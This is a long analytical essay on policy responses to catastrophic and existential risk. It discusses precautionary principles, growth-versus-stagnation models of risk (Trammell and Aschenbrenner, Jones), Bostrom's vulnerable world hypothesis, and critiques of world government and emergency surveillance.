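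Jablonowski (2009), in *Is a Safer World "Worth It"?*, accepts that his programme would require radical changes to "our whole system of living", and that people must ask whether the result is worth the effort. Minimax cannot answer that question because it considers only the worst outcomes. Buchak, in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, proposes a compromise in which policymakers give more weight to the worse possible consequences but still consider the better ones. For example, they might treat a 10% chance of disaster as if it were 20%, and then weigh the benefits of a precaution against its burdens. This would justify much of the same caution but still let them reject a particular precaution as too burdensome. Buchak's approach needs at least a rough probability, which Jablonowski doubts anyone has.

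### A narrower precautionary principle

Jablonowski applies his rule to anything that a disaster could destroy, whether a person, a business or the whole of society. Taleb and colleagues, by contrast, would let individuals risk everything they have. To avoid "paranoia and paralysis", they reserve the precautionary principle for irreversible harms that can spread through an entire system. Anyone proposing an activity that could cause such harm must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For other risks, officials can weigh costs against benefits as usual.

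The principle also requires that the harm have *fat tails*, meaning that a single event can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people, while body weight has thin tails, since practically nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Taleb and colleagues argue that close connections between places make fat tails more likely, because a shock in one place can set off others elsewhere.

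Taleb and colleagues treat nuclear power and genetically modified crops differently. A reactor accident can do great damage, but scientists have studied the harm extensively and most of it would be local, so governments can use cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power. Modified crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control, and farmers grow them over huge areas. They therefore want severe limits on modified crops. They say that in traditional breeding, a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it can spread everywhere.

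However, a gene could spread very widely without threatening civilisation. Taleb and colleagues think it is unreasonable to demand a specific account of how disaster would happen, because in a complex system the evidence may come too late. They add that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, since greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. But if the ability to spread is enough to invoke the principle, it also covers many ordinary things. They illustrate the danger of growing a single crop with the nineteenth-century potato famine, which did not involve genetically engineered potatoes. Limiting how much land any one variety may occupy might reduce that danger more than limiting genetic engineering.

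### How much to spend on precaution

Taleb and colleagues regard the harm of ruin as infinite because it is permanent, so any chance of ruin, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. But the same argument can count against precaution. If refusing a new crop adds even a tiny chance of a famine that ends civilisation, the expected harm of refusing is also infinite, and we cannot tell which choice is worse by comparing expected harms.

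Unlimited stakes also make it hard to know when to stop investigating. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2019) considers a farming technology that would reduce pesticide use but might harm ecosystems. Officials can approve it now, ban it or wait while scientists study it. Waiting has a "price of precaution", which includes the cost of the research and the extra pesticide that farmers use in the meantime. With ordinary dangers, reaching a decision eventually matters more than further certainty, and institutions have rules for when to stop, such as the standards of evidence for licensing drugs. But if the technology might end humanity, making sure seems more important than reaching any decision, so the investigation could use up all the time and money that people would otherwise spend on other aims.

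Munthe compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should practise religion because the possible punishment for unbelief is eternal. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about existential risk, replied that there is better evidence for existential risks than for hell, and that he is asking only for a moderate effort. Munthe thinks any cut-off for evidence is arbitrary until somebody justifies it. He also asks why the effort should be only moderate if the stakes are supposed to be unlimited.

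Jablonowski's natural background level would work as a stopping point for reducing risk only if officials could tell when the risk had fallen that far. Showing that a new technology adds less than one chance in 870,000 per year could itself take endless research. Officials could avoid that expense by banning the technology without studying it, but its benefits would be lost. A ban also cannot remove a danger that people did not create, such as a large meteorite.

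Munthe suggests two ways to limit the price. One is to pay much more to avoid a dangerous option when a less dangerous one is already "good enough". This gives Jablonowski's search for alternatives another use, because a society with an acceptable option can reject a riskier one without first working out exactly how risky it is. The second, which Munthe finds slightly more promising, is to adjust the ideal theory for practical reasons. Neither gives officials a figure for how much to spend.

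### Who would enforce it

Jablonowski (2009) observes in *Making Decisions Under Conditions of Risk* that many people rely on scientists, regulators, politicians and business people to understand and control the great dangers. His own programme also relies on these people. He writes in *Risk Planning on a Wider Scale* (2009) that risk planning "can only succeed if applied on a wider scale". Existing states and companies have most of the power to apply it that widely, but they would have to stop their own dangerous activities while their rivals could gain by continuing.

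Suppose ten states each run a weapons programme that adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy them all. Together they face a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century. A state that stops alone gives up the whole military advantage of its programme but lowers the chance only to about 60%. If nine stop, the chance falls to about 10%, but the tenth state has a weapon that its rivals lack. Every government could want all ten to stop and still refuse to stop first. Proposals to slow AI development face a similar difficulty.

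A ban also has to last, and people who dismantle a weapon still know how to build it. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has only an even chance of lasting 34 years. Jablonowski's warning about small risks that add up therefore applies to the ban as well as to the weapon.

A good substitute makes a ban easier to keep. Governments phased out CFCs partly because manufacturers had other coolants to sell. Weapons are harder to replace, because states want them for the advantage they give over other states. According to the notice for *Managing High-Stakes Risk*, Jablonowski hopes for an economy built on a shared "survival ethic". If people everywhere adopted such an ethic, governments would be less tempted to cheat on a ban, but a state that adopted it first would still have to deal with rivals that had not.

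Renunciation answers the exposure reading best because it removes the danger, which could otherwise disable the safety systems meant to contain it. Its negotiators remain exposed until it takes effect, so refusing a technology before anyone builds it is safest. Early refusal also keeps remedy risk low, provided people have an adequate alternative. Once they depend on the technology, giving it up could itself cause a catastrophe.

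The conflict of interest remains and may even be worse than under ordinary regulation, since a company that must close loses all its profits, while one that must install a filter can keep most of them. Acting early helps somewhat, because an industry that does not yet exist has no workers or investors to defend it. But the evidence of danger is usually weakest at that stage, and a state that expects to develop the technology first may believe it has the most to gain from going ahead.

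## The view that growth and technology supply the remedy

Aschenbrenner argues in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Proposals to give up dangerous technologies often assume instead that stopping is safe. A society that stopped developing technology today would still face danger every year from its nuclear arsenals and pathogen laboratories, and it might never develop the vaccines or detection systems that could end that danger.

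Aschenbrenner's economic model of this argument, *Existential Risk and Growth*, has changed a good deal. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in the 2020 version, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and a larger economy is more dangerous, other things equal. For the 2024 version, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell took the path of technology as given and asked how much consumption people would sacrifice for safety. They concluded that faster development usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. In December 2025, they asked instead which rate of growth minimizes total risk. Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer in the long run, but beyond it they have to choose between wealth and safety. This claim is more careful than the earlier ones because it explicitly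 allows that growth can be too fast.

### Less time at each level of technology

In the simplest model in the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider only *state risk*, which accrues for as long as a dangerous technology exists. They represent technology as a number, A, that keeps rising, and each level has its own hazard rate, δ(A). The hazard rate can rise or fall as A grows, because a new level may bring better vaccines as well as more dangerous pathogens.

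If technology advances at a speed of s units a year, society needs 1/s years to cross one unit. It therefore takes on a cumulative hazard of δ(A)/s there, and adding up all the levels gives

H = ∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA

Doubling the speed at one level halves the risk society takes on at that level and does not change the risk at any other level.

Suppose a society must pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and then a stage with 0.4%, after which it is safe. If each stage takes 50 years, the cumulative hazard H is 0.3 and the probability of catastrophe is 26%. If the society moves twice as fast, H is 0.15 and the probability is 14%. But the faster society has a higher chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years, 14% rather than 10%, because it reaches the second stage sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people who live through an acceleration may therefore wrongly conclude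 that the acceleration makes long-term survival less likely. Someone who cares only about those 50 years would still have good reason to slow down.

This works only if the path ends in safety. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. A permanent acceleration sometimes can. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.5% a year now and falls in inverse proportion to the level of technology. If technology rises each year by 2% of today's level, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. If technology instead compounds at 2% a year, H totals only 0.25 and the probability of catastrophe is about 22%. Both societies pass through the same technologies with the same hazard rates, and differ only in how fast they do so.

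Permanent stagnation, by contrast, keeps the hazard rate at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such shocks recurred often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

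This is a good argument against freezing technology permanently at a dangerous level, but it gives no reason to expect that more advanced technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has so far raised the hazard rate, anyone relying on this simple model would be accelerating "on the blind hope" that the trend reverses. The result also applies only if everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. They think supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding or slowing all research.

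### The danger of the step itself

In their slides for a 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss *transition risk*, the danger that comes from developing a technology. Their examples are a frontier virology laboratory and an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. When growth is supposed to be the remedy, transition risk is a danger created by the remedy itself.

If all risk were of this kind, permanent stagnation would be safest, because society would never run the dangerous experiments. But if society will run them sooner or later, speed alone doesn't change the total risk. Ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of causing catastrophe carry a combined chance of just under 10%, whether people run them over ten years or a hundred. Going faster raises the danger per year but reduces the number of years in the same proportion. The economist Charles Jones assumed this in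 his "Russian roulette" model of technology.

Total transition risk depends on speed if the annual risk rises more or less than in proportion to speed. Laboratories that run ten experiments one at a time can use what they learn from each to make the next one safer. If they run all ten at once, they can't do this, so the same experiments are more dangerous. When experiments are riskier run together, faster growth increases transition risk. The growth rate with the lowest total risk is then finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive" (December 2025 version, quoted in the business newsletter commentary *Strategy*, 2PM, 2026).

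The following example uses invented numbers. A society has to make one unit of technological advance and covers a fraction g of it each year. State risk adds 0.4% a year until the unit is complete, which takes 1/g years. The annual transition hazard is 10g², so it quadruples when the speed doubles. Multiplying both hazards by the number of years gives

H(g) = 0.004/g + 10g

| Speed per year | Years needed | State risk | Transition risk | H | Probability of catastrophe |
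|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 57% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 4% | 25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 8% | 12.5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 57% |

The safest speed is 2% a year, so a society moving at 1% should speed up and one moving at 4% should slow down. If the state hazard were a tenth as large, the safest speed would fall to about 0.6%.

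So a positive risk-minimising rate doesn't show whether the present rate is too low. 2PM overlooks this when it concludes that pausing "merely increases exposure time". A pause also stops transition risk while it lasts, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes for AI, and total transition risk may be lower if developers move more slowly afterwards. Knowing whether a society should speed up or slow down would require the sizes of both risks and how transition risk responds to speed, and nobody has measured these for AI or biotechnology.

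### Why a richer society might choose more safety

Economists have long discussed an environmental "Kuznets curve", on which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to want clean air more than extra goods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose that existential risk follows the same curve. This gives them a reason, missing from the simplest model, to expect the path to end safely.

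They imagine a planner who decides each year how much consumption society will give up for safety. A is now the most that society could consume, and x is the share that it does consume. The planner can lower x by banning risky production processes or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. In the authors' simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people sacrifice nothing, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep their old level of consumption and put the whole gain into safety, x is halved, which divides the hazard rate by four. Together the two changes leave it at half its original level, and nobody has become poorer.

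This works because β is larger than α. If the values were reversed, with α at 2 and β at 1, each doubling of technology would quadruple the danger, and people would have to cut x to a quarter to keep the hazard rate constant. Their actual consumption would fall by half. The authors accept that in such a world catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilisation. They assume that β is larger rather than showing it from evidence.

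According to the *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version of the model makes consumption the source of danger, although the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The model can be partly defended, since a weapon design harms nobody until someone uses resources to build the weapon. In the 2024 version the hazard rate depends on both technology and consumption, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this meets the objection. It does so where people can pay to keep a technology safe or leave it unused. But if a published method let a small group make a pandemic pathogen cheaply, a rich society could still spend heavily on detection and vaccines, but it couldn't make the method secret again.

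Even if safety is affordable, the planner has to want it. As people grow richer, another unit of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose if civilisation ends. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a γ of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise the planner keeps accepting danger in exchange for more consumption, and the hazard rate settles at a constant level or falls too slowly. Several empirical estimates cited in the paper put γ above 1.

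Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set γ at 1.5 and technological growth at 2% a year, and chose the other numbers so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today. The rate peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2049 and then falls. The probability of surviving all years from today onward is about 65%. The planner sacrifices nothing for safety until the peak. They call this potentially unappealing and say that a small change to the hazard formula would remove it.

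With these numbers, the formulas also imply that the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. About nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Consumption eventually grows by 0.8% a year, though 2% would be possible, because the planner gives up a share of potential consumption that keeps rising towards 100%. A government following this policy would have to keep persuading voters, for centuries, to forgo most of their potential income to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that had never happened.

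Faster growth helps only slightly in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. If technology leapt forward ten years today, the probability of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, the same gain as from a safety measure that cut the hazard rate by 2.6% at every future date. Growth reduces risk in their model partly because it brings forward the day "when regulation is severe", and they say that their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies.

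In the 2024 version, an optimal planner also reduces the effect of transition risk. With the simulation's values, faster progress would still lower total risk after the peak as long as the annual transition hazard rose more slowly than the fifth power of speed. In the table above it rises with the square, so such a planner could make speeds well above 2% safe. But the authors admit that their formula exaggerates how cheaply people can protect several experiments at once. It suits wastewater monitoring, which can give early warning of an outbreak from any number of laboratories, but not protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy.

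### How much risk is growth worth?

A high γ makes safety more attractive and dangerous growth less attractive. Jones drew the conclusion about growth in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). According to the summary in Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, people with typical risk aversion should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic gain alone, and even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction.

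A simple calculation shows why. Let C be consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is just worth living, and suppose a year of life is worth 1 − 1/C, which corresponds to a γ of 2. Someone with a C of 5 has a wellbeing of 0.8. Unlimited wealth would raise that only to 1, so she should accept at most a 20% chance of death to get it.

In practice, the planner should accept a lower risk of extinction, because ordinary growth will bring her society much of the gain anyway. If consumption would grow by 2% a year without the gamble, a planner who discounts future wellbeing by 2% a year should accept at most a 10% chance of extinction in return for unlimited wealth now. A planner who discounts it by 0.1% a year should accept about 1%. Caring more about the future makes the gamble worse, because the extra wealth matters mostly in the early years, while extinction is permanent.

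Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens lives. If the technology also doubled the years people had left, the person in the first calculation could accept a 60% chance of death, because the value of a longer life has no ceiling like the one on the value of wealth. The tolerable risk then depends on whose lives count, since people alive today might welcome a gamble that is terrible for everyone who would otherwise be born later.

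Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare futures that range from explosive growth to human extinction. The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh reports in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the country's Treasury, that in some versions of their model the representative person would prefer not to develop transformative AI. Even a small probability of catastrophe can justify large investments in safety. The revised abstract of *The Economics of p(doom)* calls current global efforts in AI safety and alignment research insufficient for the scale and urgency of the risks.

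In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) turned from how much risk to accept to how much to pay to reduce it. According to Leigh, some versions of the model justify spending 1% of GDP every year even if future generations are given no weight. Jones's baseline figure, which also ignores future generations, is above 8% of GDP. He compares this with the roughly 4% of GDP that society gave up to limit deaths from COVID.

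Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that much of this literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. If other technologies are already dangerous, refusing AI leaves those dangers in place, and AI might help to remove them. This is correct, but the size of the effect matters. At the 0.1% annual hazard rate in their simulation, delaying AI by ten years would add about one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, even if AI would remove all other dangers the moment it arrived. Someone who puts the risk from AI itself at 10%, and expects ten more years of safety research to reduce it to 8%, should still prefer the delay. That conclusion would reverse only if the existing dangers were much larger, or if the extra years did very little to make AI safer.

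### The planner and actual governments

The argument does not require a far-sighted planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that their simplest model leaves open whether faster growth could raise the risk when the policymaker cares little about long-term survival. In the model with policy, they find that it doesn't, at least for state risk. The planner in their simulation discounts the future by 2% a year, so a benefit a century away counts for only about 14% of the same benefit today. Even this planner spends more on safety as society gets richer, because the next few decades become more valuable.

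But unlike any actual institution, the planner counts the whole worldwide loss from a catastrophe and has a policy that everyone obeys. A company developing a dangerous technology keeps the profits and bears only a small part of the harm, which is the conflict of interest in the self-referential problem. The model shows what a society would do if it had already solved that problem.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy may shrink or even reverse the benefit of acceleration. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the response to existential risk is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at conventional rates. They also cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly 0.0001% of world output. They think this figure greatly understates what the world sacrifices for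 safety, because it leaves out the burden of regulation and money spent on guarding against smaller disasters. Even a thousand times as much would have been only about 0.1% of world output, compared with the 1% that Jones's more modest calculations support.

A counterexample in the same paper shows how growth can do harm when policy doesn't respond to it. Suppose safety improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, and the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of survival. If A grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate falls so slowly that catastrophe is certain.

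In the same example, stagnation is safer than either kind of growth. If A stays at 1 forever, the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. The claim that stagnation makes catastrophe inevitable therefore depends on assuming that safety stops improving when technology does. A society with no new technology could still dismantle weapons, build trust with its rivals and train better inspectors. Higher incomes don't shorten some of this work. Legislators need time to understand a technology before they can regulate it, and states need time to learn whether a treaty partner keeps its word. Slower growth gives institutions more time to catch up if safety comes mainly from this kind of learning, but faster growth is more likely to help if safety comes mainly from vaccines, sensors and the money to pay for them.

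Leigh argues that companies and states have strong incentives to increase dangerous capabilities, which bring profits or strategic advantage, but weaker incentives to invest in defence, since much of the benefit goes to rivals and future generations. The growth that markets and governments produce may therefore include too little protective technology, even if a balanced acceleration would be safe.

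Greater wealth could help with part of this problem. Suppose a pandemic detection system costs $100 billion a year and lowers risk by an amount the world values at $300 billion. A country that receives a fifth of the benefit gains $60 billion, so it will not pay for the system alone. If everyone becomes five times richer and values safety in proportion, that country's gain rises to $300 billion. If the cost has not also risen, the country now has reason to build the system even if nobody else contributes.

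Military rivalry is harder to remedy through growth. When Aschenbrenner posted a draft of his model online in 2019 as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman objected that fear of rivals drives much of the most dangerous spending, however rich a society is. If two states each keep spending 3% of their income on an arms race, they will spend five times as much when they are five times richer, and neither will be more secure. Each would be rich enough to stop long before that, but it would also have more wealth to protect, and neither would want to stop first without some assurance that the other would stop too.

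## The view that a world authority is needed

A body with power over both states could give them that assurance by ordering both to stop and sending inspectors to check. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a general reason for wanting such a body, though he declines to say whether it outweighs the objections. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

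### If the bomb had been easy to make

When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard a bomb would be to build. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

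Szilard would have had to tell other physicists the secret to persuade them to keep quiet. A government could have closed the physics departments, but students barred from their field would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot after people had blown up a few cities.

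His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

- **Weak preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to stop practically every individual or small group from doing something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
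- **Weak global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Varied motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, the rest would still destroy 80 cities. If any one of them could release a pathogen that killed billions, even a 99.99% chance of stopping each attempt would leave only about a 45% chance of stopping all 8,000. These figures assume that everyone with the motive also gets the means and tries, which is unlikely for a technology that takes skill. But they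 show why ordinary policing, which tolerates some failures, would not be enough.

"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Survivors could learn from a disaster of that size, so it need not be a catastrophe, meaning a harm that allows no second attempt. Bostrom uses the lower threshold because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic measures, and many people would accept considerable surveillance to prevent the deaths of a billion others. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

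### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a technology that lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. In his other three examples, catastrophe doesn't require anyone to want to destroy the world.

In "safe first strike", the danger comes from powerful states with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after an attack, partly because its enemy could not find all its submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived relatively unharmed. Each side would then have had reason to strike out of fear that the other was about to.

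In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, a great many people each do slight damage. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the world might have faced warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No driver or factory owner could have caused this alone, but each would still have gained by burning fuel. Bostrom suspects that a saving worth less than 1% of income could tempt half the world's population to act this way.

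In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into another form and destroys the planet. Physicists who have studied this possibility consider the chance negligible, but their calculations could contain a mistake. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

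### Watching individuals and compelling states

Bostrom considers some less drastic responses first. He thinks stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and a disaster in itself, though he favours slowing particularly dangerous research and speeding up protective technology. He also thinks changing people's motives would help little if mass destruction became easy. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause it (the "apocalyptic residual") might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because some technologies would need just one willing user.

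Bostrom argues that a general solution would need two new capacities. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction. To show what this could involve, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if a tag cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output.

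The other capacity is global governance strong enough to make unwilling states cooperate. It could deal with "safe first strike" by ordering all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and then inspecting for compliance. For "worse global warming", it could force every state to cut emissions. Ordinary policing would probably be enough in that case, since officials can punish polluters after the fact. Easy mass destruction might require both capacities, because one state that refused to monitor its citizens could shelter someone who killed billions elsewhere.

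Neither capacity offers much protection against the fatal experiment, which Bostrom defines as an accident in which people would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they had misjudged the danger. A world authority could make everyone wait for more research, but it could also make the same mistake and fund the experiment.

A world authority does seem to escape the self-referential problem where rivalry is the cause. In the earlier example of ten states, none wants to be the first to stop its weapons programme. If an authority could compel all ten to stop at once, no state would have to give up an advantage that the others kept. The authority would also have no military rival, so it would have less reason to want a more dangerous weapon.

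### The rivals have to create it

No such authority exists, and the states whose rivalry makes it necessary would have to set it up. Bostrom's own example, the Cold War, is discouraging. Both superpowers accepted that an accident or a crisis could annihilate them. They could have cut the risk substantially, and saved more than ten trillion dollars, by getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

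An authority with inspectors and the power to punish cheating would make it easier for states to trust each other to disarm. But each state would then have to trust the authority, and a government that fears its rival will cheat on a treaty may also fear that the rival will gain control of the authority.

Timing makes this harder. States must be convinced that they need an agreement, then negotiate it and build institutions to carry it out. By the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Meanwhile, somebody might turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon within days. Bostrom concludes that the protection may have to be in place before anyone can see the particular danger. That is also when governments have the least reason to give up sovereignty. On the exposure reading of the problem, if they wait for a clear warning, the disaster may destroy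 the agreement and its institutions before they can work.

One superpower could skip the negotiations by becoming strong enough to impose its terms on everyone else. Bostrom says this would in theory satisfy his hypothesis. But a state that seemed about to become dominant would give its rivals a reason to attack while they still could, as in "safe first strike". The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), doubts that any state could keep a technological breakthrough to itself for long enough. He thinks a world government would have to form democratically, perhaps over centuries, through regional unions like the European Union. If he is right, it would arrive far too late for a danger that appears this century.

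### A tyranny with no outside

Bostrom warns that a world authority would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. He also worries about surveillance that governments build for emergencies and promise to leave switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on.

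Caplan explains why such a regime might last. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes became milder only because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan denies that economic failure forced this change, since communist rule was very secure while millions were starving. He thinks the new leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide that comparison by closing its borders, but then it stops learning from other countries and eventually becomes too weak to resist them.

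A totalitarian world state would not face this choice, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its future leaders would also have no freer country to compare it with. Genetic tests or brain scans might help it keep sceptics out of the ruling party, and longer lifespans could delay the problem of succession. Caplan admits that he has very few cases to work from, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation.

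Such a regime might also be bad at averting catastrophes, the job it was created to do. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news. When these regimes take a danger seriously, they can mobilise enormous resources, as Stalin did to build nuclear weapons. A world authority that became tyrannical might therefore act forcefully against the dangers its leaders recognised but miss those their subordinates were afraid to mention.

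Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He presents these numbers as guesses meant to make disagreements clearer. Even a 25% risk doesn't settle whether unification is worth it, because other dangers totaling only 0.03% a year would also create a 26% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. The answer depends on how much of that other danger unification removes, and on how bad a very long tyranny would be compared with extinction. Caplan suggests that an eternal tyranny might be worse than extinction.

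He grants that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. But he thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction, since many countries that "did nothing" about poverty grew rich anyway. That lesson comes from problems that left people time to change course, so it is less useful for a danger that might not leave them that time.

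Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a *democratic* world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than today's arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin as a democracy, and that the danger is what it could become once no free countries remained outside it. Bostrom also argues in his paper that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might prevent a cruder one built in a panic, and he limits the powers he has in mind to the very worst dangers. But a body that could force a nuclear state to disarm could force it to do almost anything else, whatever the body's founding treaty allowed.

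### Emergency powers and the stomp reflex

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the trouble begins earlier, with who decides which risks are worth taking. Some people would accept constant surveillance to prevent a speculative disaster, while others would find it appalling. Experts cannot settle this by calculation, because it depends on what people value. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate proposals for reducing catastrophic risk, and a wider public to approve them before governments act.

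They also fear what they call the *stomp reflex*, in which frightened governments respond to a crisis with emergency powers that strengthen existing authority and hide it from scrutiny. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Act became part of the basis for a surveillance network that outlasted the emergency. The threat of nuclear war had already led the country to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. The threat of human extinction would give governments an even stronger excuse for such measures.

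The stomp reflex may not even make people safer. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is only suggestive, since governments may use more powers when a disaster is going badly in ways the researchers could not measure. They add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the armies, technology firms and powerful states that create the worst hazards often control the surveillance. If the same groups ran the world's preventive policing, they would again have a conflict of interest and would not be monitoring themselves.

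Cremer and Kemp describe the Panopticon as Bostrom's "preferred solution". This is unfair, because he uses it as an illustration and explicitly leaves the overall judgement open. But their warning doesn't depend on what he prefers, because an aspiring autocrat could quote his list of policy implications, which includes worldwide real-time surveillance, and leave out his reservations.

It is less clear that democracy would restrain the stomp reflex. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, for example about using nuclear weapons. But their main examples of emergency powers come from a democracy. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Citizens' assemblies would have to deliberate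 before the panic. Even a well-informed vote in one country does not bind its rivals, so democratic control protects against tyranny better than against an arms race.

### Milder designs

States could adopt more limited measures without creating a world government, but each measure covers only some dangers and requires something that states may not want to give.

Bostrom proposes tighter control of biotechnology. A few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, so laboratories would no longer need their own machines for making it, and staff in certain laboratories would undergo background checks. States would have to license their own laboratories and companies, which most could do without giving up any sovereignty. But they would all have to apply similar standards, or someone turned away by one country could go to a laxer one.

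A ban on a single technology requires states to give up something they might use. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques and, according to Cremer and Kemp, seems to have curtailed further research. They take this as evidence that states can stop a dangerous technology without universal surveillance. But weather modification may have been easy to give up if generals did not expect much from it.

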